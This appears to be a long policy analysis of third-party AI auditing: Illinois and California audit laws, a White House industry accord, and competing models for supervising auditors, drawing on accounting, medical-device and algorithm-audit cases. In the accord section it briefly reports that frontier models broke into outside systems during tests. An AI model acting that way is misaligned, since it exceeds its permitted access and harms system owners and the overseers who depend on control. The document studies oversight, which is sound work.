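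The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it hard to defend the audit opinion later, and nobody else will be able to check the working papers properly.

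### Who sees the Illinois report

The signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

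Those two offices may also request the report, but the act specifies access "with redactions", so it gives no state body an express right to read the whole report. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

Another section exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. The best grounds might be in the redacted passages. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, the confidential examples lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring.

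The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly disclosure statement on matters such as its ownership, or for leaving false information in it. Only the attorney general can seek larger penalties, and must sue to do so. These apply to a developer that has no audit, fails to publish the required documents, makes misleading statements or breaches its own framework, so an honest audit report can give the state evidence of a violation. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The act provides no penalty for a careless auditor and no procedure for removing one.

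### What "generally accepted auditing standards" could mean

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". To American accountants, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, and nobody could apply them directly to a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. The act does not define the phrase or require anyone to write standards for AI.

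There are several candidates, each of which covers part of the work:

- **Accountants' assurance standards.** ISAE 3000 and the American institute's attestation standards cover evidence, independence and the form of the opinion, but do not explain how to test a model.
- **Evaluators' standards.** AEF-1 suits evaluations of models, but has less to offer on checking a whole company's compliance.
- **Industry practice.** The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) outlines how the forum's member companies arrange outside assessments. Those companies include likely auditees.
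- **Research proposals.** *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines almost exactly the task that Illinois has set, which is to check whether a company complies with its own safety framework. It is a proposal, so it cannot yet be called generally accepted.

An auditor could also use the AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much of the developer's information it took on trust.

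The most workable reading applies the accountants' standards to the procedure and specialist practice to the technical tests. The wording supports this because it calls for standards "and" best practices, and lets the auditor contract with safety experts instead of employing them. A large accounting firm could then sign the report and hire an evaluator to examine the tests. According to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, said that people broadly expect developers to be able to use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC.

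Until a court or the attorney general settles the meaning, two auditors could choose different standards and both claim to comply. That happened in Europe, where X's successive auditors used different definitions of reasonable assurance even though the Commission had supplied one.

### Independent verification organisations in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both Californian laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as independent verification organisations. The Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedure for withdrawing it by 1 January 2028. The act sets no date for the first designation.

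The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) refers to a "California AI Standards and Safety Commission", but the enacted text on the same page creates no commission. A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill defined one, which may explain the mistake. In the final version, the agency consults working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

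An applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it would use, and the agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical expertise and independence from the developers it would assess. The organisation may charge a developer market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Each year it reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding, but it does not have to report what its audits found. The agency can withdraw the designation for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor records.

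Developers do not have to use these organisations, and the act expressly bars making an audit a condition of developing or operating an AI system in the state. The legal benefit to developers is modest. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use the audit to argue that it was careful, while the injured person could ask what the auditor found and whether the developer acted on it.

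### The Californian register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates a wider group. By 1 January 2029 the same agency must open a public register, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

The 2025 version of the definition covered only audits that a state statute required, according to a California Senate analysis, and would have left the register almost empty. The enacted definition has no such limit. A firm that a developer voluntarily hires to check its compliance with SB 53 will need to register. A journalist who sends queries to a chatbot will not need to register, because the work does not assess internal controls for a client. It is less clear whether the auditor of a San Francisco company needs to register to do the Illinois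 audit. That audit would examine much the same controls as SB 53 requires, but AB 1405 disclaims any effect on audits under other statutes that start to operate before it does.

Auditors who register must list their qualifications, the laws they audit against and the standards they use, but they do not have to pass an exam. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones are available, a condition that the Illinois act lacks. They give their reports to the auditee. Each report must identify anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The act does not require anyone to publish these reports. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

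The rules on moving between auditor and auditee became looser as the bill progressed. The successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show what changed:

| Situation | Earlier version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor wants a job with the auditee | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only while taking part in the audit |
| Auditor used to work for the auditee | Banned for 12 months after leaving | Banned for 12 months if the person had material responsibility for, or took part in, what is under audit |
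| Other ties | No financial interest except the fee | No tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Auditor helped design the system | No express ban | Banned if the auditor's contribution was material |

An earlier analysis by the California Assembly described amendments to "further restrict the revolving door" between auditors and developers. Under the enacted version, an auditor could accept a job with the developer days after signing the audit report. Discussing the job during the audit would be a violation, but it would be hard to prove. The general test covers some ties that a fixed list would miss, such as a close business relationship between the two firms. The ban on auditors evaluating their own work is also an important addition, since AI audit firms often sell advice.

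Licensed accountants must register too, but the act deems them to meet its rules on independence and report contents if they comply with their own professional standards. This spares them a second set of rules on conflicts of interest, where their own are well developed. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it informs the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The arrangement is less reassuring about competence, because the act directly requires other auditors to have a team with the specialised expertise the audit needs, whereas for accountants this depends on a general professional duty that a board with little experience of AI would have to interpret.

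### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It followed a series of incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests. The two-page document, one page of which holds the signatures, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

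- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the response

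The arrangement closely resembles the three lines model with outside assurance added. The audit report goes to the board committee, and the accord does not provide for the government or the public to see it.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no regulatory requirements and no penalty. It does not set audit criteria or say who qualifies as an auditor, and the words "auditor or evaluator" cover very different kinds of work. One company could hire an accounting firm to inspect approvals and logs, another could hire a laboratory to attack its model, and both would have kept their promise. As Desai points out, the text also does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the assessors' work, though her own firm would probably benefit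 from such rules.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that they had since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring external safety auditors, and dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on standards for the controls those auditors will assess. An auditor hired on these terms should make sure its contract lets it revise the audit's scope.

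### The four instruments compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Compulsory for developers from 2028 | Voluntary; criteria due by 2028 | Compulsory for auditors from 2029 | Voluntary |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Auditors that seek designation | Anyone who sells or conducts covered audits | Six signatories |
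| What is audited | Compliance with the framework and reporting duties; internal controls | Risks of an AI system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether safety controls work |
| Against what | The act and the developer's own framework | Methods the organisation proposes and standards the state identifies | State law | Not specified |
| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest | An organisation the state has designated | A registered auditor | An "external auditor or evaluator" |
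| Who sees the report | The public and the state, with redactions | Not specified | The auditee | A committee of the board |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Loss of designation | Removal from the register | None |

Illinois requires an audit but does not vet the auditors. California will vet auditors, and a developer could choose a firm with a Californian designation for its Illinois audit. Illinois does not require this, however, and California does not require an audit at all.

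### Reasons for and against

Supporters of audits argue that relying on companies' own disclosures is a weak form of oversight. Wisor said that AI companies "grade their own homework". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong third-party verification, officials may be able to enforce California's law only in fairly egregious cases. A regulator can see that a framework is missing from a website, but it will learn that a test was skipped only if somebody looks at the records or an employee reports it. New York City's experience with hiring tools supports the argument, since the department relied on complaints and received two in two years.

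A second argument compares AI with finance. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, told Californian legislators that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. The comparison fairly explains why audits are useful, but every AI framework is different, unlike the standard accounts that investors can read.

Developers have commercial reasons to accept audits. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI included third-party audits in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law. A legal duty also makes developers' rivals pay for audits. A developer that already works with outside evaluators has less to lose from a general requirement than one that does not.

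Opponents object mainly to the timing. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and said that a register without them would "breed distrust". NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Illinois legislators that SB 315 created "an impossible compliance burden" because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, according to *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*. *Illinois passes landmark AI safety bill requiring audits of AI companies* reports two more complaints, that auditors would have to make subjective judgements and that companies would have to show sensitive information to outsiders. Illinois legislators responded by amending the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications, protect proprietary data and remove individuals' right to sue.

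The objection is weaker against the audit Illinois chose than against an audit of whether a model is safe, because auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Promises that involve a technical judgement, such as a commitment to apply "adequate" safeguards, will be harder to audit. An auditor could report that the company followed its procedure for deciding what was adequate, and state clearly that it had not assessed whether the decision was right.

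Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because auditors have little reason to agree on methods for work that nobody commissions. The Chamber's warning about uneven quality is still justified. New York City's compulsory audits created a market before good standards existed, and some auditors published mathematically impossible ratios.

Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, objects that laws such as SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. SB 813 is less exposed to this problem than most laws because it leaves the tests to the verifiers instead of prescribing them, and requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The greater danger is that developers do not have to use it. Albergotti also describes the law as a framework for testing models before release, but the enacted text does not require such testing.

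### Carnegie's advice on implementation

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* defends the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Officials should then use what they learn to develop stricter or better rules.

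Singer and colleagues identify early choices that will shape the system for years, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. Detail matters more in Illinois, where the framework supplies the audit criteria. If Californian officials accept a framework in which a developer promises "appropriate" testing, an Illinois auditor will probably have to audit against the same vague promise, since the developer is unlikely to write a stricter document for one state. But detailed frameworks have a drawback, because a company that risks a penalty for breaking any promise may make fewer of them.

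The guide also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system, and treats SB 53 as a first step. SB 813 and AB 1405 address part of that need, but the "verify" half of the policy will remain weak as long as developers can decline an audit. Several contributors to the guide have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the rules. One writer now works at Anthropic and another at California's emergency services office, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

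### Federal bills and state audits

Federal policy still relies on companies to police themselves. Duball reads the White House's accord with major AI developers as a decision to stay with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress or an agency might eventually turn its commitments into "laws or regulations". The signatories and the administration disagree about how much more is needed. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

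The main proposal in the House of Representatives is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As a draft, it places no duties on developers. OpenAI has proposed a separate blueprint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this blueprint is a sequence, though it looks like a list of obligations, because audits and other important requirements depend on steps it does not spell out. For instance, required audits cannot produce comparable reports until there are criteria and qualified auditors.

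Congress could override state law, including the Illinois audit requirement, and developers would then face only the audit required by the federal statute, if any. If Congress does not, a developer may still comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state act, but only if Illinois has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal measure must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, along with comparable incident reporting. The White House accord could not qualify, because it requires nothing and has no rules on reporting incidents to the government.

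## Which bodies should set the rules and supervise auditors

An audit regime involves four separate jobs, and a law can provide for one without the others, so Illinois can require audits without vetting the auditors.

Algorithm auditing needs one or more bodies to write the audit criteria and auditing standards, decide which firms may sign audit opinions, and catch and punish firms that sign without examining the evidence.

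| Regime | Writes the criteria | Writes the auditing standards | Admits auditors | Punishes bad audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of American public companies | Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body | PCAOB | State boards license accountants; the PCAOB registers firms | PCAOB and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | International standards bodies | International standards bodies | National accreditation bodies | Accreditation bodies, by withdrawing accreditation |
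| Platform audits under the DSA | EU legislators, with benchmarks from the platforms | European Commission, in outline | The platform that hires the auditor | No dedicated body |
| New York City's bias audits | City officials, who set no minimum ratio | City officials, mainly for the calculation | Nobody | No dedicated body |

In the last two regimes, no body is responsible for disciplining careless auditors. These are also the regimes where auditors gave the same label different meanings or published impossible ratios.

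### A profession under a public board

Until 2002 American accountants largely supervised themselves. Their institute wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed each other's work. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Around the time of the collapse, Andersen passed a review by its rival Deloitte.

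Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients and created the PCAOB. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, appoints the board's five members. A levy on public companies and brokers funds most of the board's work. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and review a selection of audit files. Inspections can lead to cases that end in fines or bans.

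Some foreign governments refused to admit the board's inspectors, so researchers could compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. In 2016 the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux found that the auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. The countries also differed in other ways, but the finding suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more candid.

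Inspectors still find many poor audits. The auditor had signed without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a further improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms, and *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results at the six largest. The rates overstate the problem somewhat, because inspectors pick many audits for their difficulty, and missing evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But they are high for a profession with long experience and detailed rules. The rates are also public, whereas researchers spent 18 months finding the New York bias audits before they could judge them.

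*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes applying this model to AI, with compulsory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. Farley and Lansang expect a "virtuous cycle" in which the public comes to value audits, legislators require more of them, and developers build better systems.

One of their examples shows why the supervisor matters. An auditor finds that an insurer overcharges people in certain districts because its model relies on old accident data. The auditor then plans the remedy, adds new controls to the insurer's systems, and monitors compliance in later audits. That auditor would be checking its own work, a conflict that the reforms after Enron were meant to prevent. A board for AI would have to make the insurer hire a different firm to fix the problem.

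A board also needs criteria to enforce. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed American audit systems in areas such as finance, pollution, transport and health care. It compared how they choose targets, keep auditors independent, give them access and legal protection, set professional standards, and act on the results. Nearly all had specific rules defining the audit's scope. Auditors of organic food, for instance, work to a federal standard. The paper contrasts this with audits of companies' environmental and social conduct, where vague criteria can turn certificates into "cheap talk". Accountants already had detailed criteria when Congress created the PCAOB, but an AI board might begin with little more than developers' own promises.

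The main objection to this model is that industry or politicians can weaken the board. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, and some of its partners obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG then reworked some of the files. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million for this and for cheating in training exams. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's procedural rules blocked the measure. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to revamp its inspections and its new standard on how firms control the quality of their audits, according to *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026).

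Part of the inspectors' job would be easier for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that a board could reread every audit file instead of a selection. That only works if the files exist, and Illinois lets developers restrict what auditors copy. A supervisor would therefore need its own right to see the original records.

### Standards bodies and accreditation

International standards bodies can write both the criteria and the auditing standards, and accreditation bodies can check the firms that apply them. Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group's letter opposing California's SB 813, argues for this approach because AI products cross borders and companies would rather meet one international standard than a different one in each state. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has published more than 20 standards, and the accreditation system is already in place.

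The alliance also criticised the bill for not requiring the state's designated verifiers to have a minimum level of experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. The criticism is fair, but the alliance has an interest in the outcome and prefers companies' own impact assessments to outside audits. Its members disagree on the matter. OpenAI, which is a member, supported both of California's auditing bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

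A scandal over breast implants shows how this model can fail. About 300,000 women received implants from Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. European law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to do this. PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared.

TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced each visit in advance. It did not examine the business records or have the implants tested. Purchase records could have shown that PIP bought too little of the declared gel for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

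The failure came from a weak auditing standard rather than from admitting an unqualified auditor, since TÜV Rheinland had the official approval it needed. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had been under no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might be faulty. The certifier's liability was also uncertain. French courts eventually held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women, while Germany's highest civil court rejected the claim that had led to the European ruling.

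The EU now requires manufacturers of most medium- and high-risk medical devices to undergo an unannounced audit at least once every five years. A certifier of AI companies could do something similar without a site visit, by sending test CVs to a hiring tool through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the scores with those in the records the vendor prepared for the audit. Management system audits under ISO/IEC 42001 do not require such tests.

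Even with a strict certifier, the question of who should write the criteria remains. Standards committees consist largely of experts whose employers pay for their time. That may be acceptable when the committee is setting rules on how auditors keep records, but it is harder to defend when the committee is limiting how often a tool may reject good applicants, because those applicants have no representative on it.

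### Private verifiers with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators and require every company to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and one whose clients missed the target would lose its licence.

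Using private firms is attractive because they can pay for scarce experts and change their tests faster than a legislature can change a law. The government would still decide what level of safety the public gets.

The proposal works best for harms frequent enough to count, such as car accidents, rather than for rare catastrophes. Suppose developers under a careful verifier would cause one catastrophe in 100 years on average, and those under a careless verifier one in 20 years. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 95% under the careful verifier and 77% under the careless one. A government that judged verifiers by results would usually see no difference between them before a catastrophe happened. It would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' work, as the PCAOB does with auditors, which requires some of the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

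California's SB 813 began as a voluntary version of this idea, with legal protection as the incentive. The March 2025 draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have required the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, certification would have been a complete defence against a claim for damages, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

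The committee's staff gave the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its cars, notices serious safety faults and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff also warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for clients.

That draft provided for little supervision. The attorney general had to designate at least one body, could not modify that body's plan for certifying products, and would learn about its independence from a report the body wrote itself. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, thought only a few bodies could qualify and named itself as one.

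The legal protection shrank as the bill progressed:

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit if the product injures someone |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Bars the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Courts presume that the developer took due care, but the injured person can rebut this |
| Enacted in September 2026 | An audit under an identified standard is relevant evidence, but does not decide the case |

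The April 2025 amendments had already limited the presumption to developers, so it no longer protected the company that ran the cars. Opponents included the Consumer Attorneys of California, who pointed out that courts could always consider whether a company had followed a sound standard. The enacted law comes close to their position.

The federal Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, still a discussion draft, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because large developers would have to take part. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that each would retain a licensed verifier twice a year. A single federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the verifiers' qualifications and standards of practice, receive their findings, and suspend or revoke their licences. The verifiers would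 also judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, while the Illinois audit covers only whether the developer follows it.

### Government as the auditor

Public auditors do not need to please a client. Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI regulation should follow the example of agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified third party test the most capable models and that the government have the power to block the release of unsafe ones.

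The FAA's record is mixed. For years it authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because they knew the aircraft best. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress tightened the agency's control over such delegation in 2020. A public body that lacks experts can end up depending on the company it supervises. *Outsider Oversight* found a similar pattern at the Food and Drug Administration. To assess medical AI, the agency relied largely on companies' own tests, which used limited historical data.

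Sector regulators know their industries. In *Auditing algorithms*, the British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications suggested that they could explain when an outside audit would count as evidence of compliance, write guidance for auditors, help turn legal duties into testable criteria, and accredit audit firms. They also suggested secure channels through which auditors and the public could report harm. Most of these roles involve supervising other auditors rather than doing the audits.

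Britain's financial regulator can already appoint an outside expert to examine a bank and make the bank pay, so the bank cannot pick a lenient examiner. If the same power covered the lender's scoring model, a specialist firm would still do the audit, but the lender would not choose the firm.

Dividing the work by sector leaves gaps between regulators. A CV-screening tool handles personal data, so the data protection regulator could examine it. But the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law in Britain, and is not part of the group that wrote the paper.

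Governments have set up specialist laboratories for frontier models. Britain founded its laboratory, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. Taxpayers fund it, and its staff can work with secret information about weapons that a private auditor may be unable to get. However, the government gave it no power to demand access to models, so it relied on developers to agree. The government has also signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to promote AI in public services, so public funding does not remove every conflict of interest.

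National audit offices are more independent of the government of the day, and the law gives them access to public bodies' records. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an examination of nine algorithms that the Dutch government used. The framework it had prepared the year before covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, security and ethics.

Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police had a system that predicted where and when crimes were likely, but did not check it for bias. Two other bodies had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of these, the identity data office, could not itself guarantee that its software judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. A private vendor under a voluntary audit might have kept such findings out of the report.

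The court followed this with a wider survey in 2024, which counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and had entered only about 5% in the public register of algorithms. The survey shows that a close examination of nine systems can reveal little about the rest. The court can only recommend changes. Its remit is also limited to public money, so it could not have audited a supermarket's hiring software.

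### Journalists, academics and the people affected

Outsiders often find the problem first. Journalists reported in 2023 that the Dutch student grant agency was accusing students with a migration background of fraud far more often than others, and the external audit came afterwards.

Birhane and colleagues compared audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to accountability. Much academic work stops at measuring a fault, which is often not enough. Results also depend on whether the auditors choose a target that matters to the people harmed, and on whether someone can press for change through publicity, a lawsuit or a regulator.

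Publicity about an audit can push companies to improve their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how accurately three companies' facial analysis products identified people's sex. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft and 34.7% for IBM. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the rates had fallen to 1.5% and 17.0%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The pressure on the companies named in the first study had apparently not reached their competitors.

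Public bodies changed their methods too. According to *Outsider Oversight*, NIST had tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After *Gender Shades*, it began measuring them and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Outsiders choose their own criteria, so their audits can leave open which criteria should apply. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements could be true, for the same reason that the CV tool could pass one fairness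 measure and fail another. ProPublica had no authority to decide which measure the courts should use.

Outsiders also cannot provide regular coverage. A newspaper may examine a tool once and never return, and its reporters cannot see a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies to admit several evaluation organisations at once and let them report how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff. This would suit specialist evaluators, but journalists and groups of benefit claimants would still lack access.

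### What the choice depends on

No model prevents capture, in which a supervisor or auditor comes to serve the industry it should be checking. KPMG obtained confidential information from a public board, Boeing employees did much of the FAA's work, and Fathom sponsored a bill that might have given it a licence. How auditors are assigned and paid probably matters more than whether they are public or private, as the Gujarat experiment suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes that one independent organisation accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer pay them. However, whoever ran that organisation would have great power over the evaluators and would need a supervisor too.

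An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for AI audits. The main objection, raised by the California Chamber of Commerce, was that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field. But the PCAOB's five members have a large professional staff to help them write standards. The objection is a good reason to give a commission its own staff and specialist working groups, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested. Legislators removed the commission from the bill on 24 August 2026.

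How fast a body needs to work depends on its job. Legislators can write rules on conflicts of interest into law because such rules can last for decades. They can leave tests of a model's hacking ability, which may be out of date within months, to a body that can revise them often. International committees may be too slow for such tests, since even the EU's standards for its AI Act missed their deadline.

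An auditor's access to an algorithm depends mainly on its legal powers. The Dutch auditors could examine the police algorithm because the law entitled them to, while evaluators of frontier models have mostly had to ask developers for access. A private firm with a statutory right to see a developer's records may learn more than a government laboratory without one.

The planned Californian commission also addressed legitimacy by reserving seats for large and small AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, the accounting profession and the attorney general. Such a body would have a better claim than a committee of vendors or a court of auditors to decide how many good applicants a hiring tool may reject. Expertise alone cannot settle that question, because answering it involves choosing who bears the harm from errors.

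Liability can be too weak or too strong. A certified developer that is completely shielded from liability has little financial reason to keep looking for faults. But an auditor that faces ruin for one mistake may refuse to give an opinion, and fear of liability may be one reason large firms declined to judge the matters the European Commission was investigating. Severe punishment is also hard to use in a small field. A criminal conviction in 2002 destroyed Arthur Andersen and reduced the five big accounting firms to four, but the Supreme Court overturned it three years later. If only three firms could audit frontier models, a regulator would hesitate to ban one. Fines, and bans on individual partners, would be more credible.

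In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways risk arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people. Each oversight model is especially vulnerable to one of these failures, and another model can often remedy it.

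| Model | Likeliest failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Profession under a public board | Neglects harms that the criteria leave out | Sector regulators or legislators write the criteria |
| Standards and accreditation | Misses risks that prepared documents do not show | Public inspectors test products without notice |
| Licensed private verifiers | Protects companies that choose lenient verifiers | The government assigns verifiers and rechecks their work |
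| Government as auditor | Misses risks that its staff cannot assess | Regulators appoint outside experts at the company's expense |
| Journalists, academics and affected people | Misses risks visible only in internal records | Official auditors must investigate credible outside findings |

Given these remedies, the four jobs should probably go to different bodies. Elected legislators and sector regulators have the best claim to write criteria that involve value judgements. Professional and standards bodies can write most of the auditing standards, and accreditation bodies can admit the firms. A public board with its own inspectors should punish bad audits, because neither the auditee nor a competing auditor can be trusted to do so. Outsiders should be able to bring the board evidence, because companies will rarely complain about auditors they chose.
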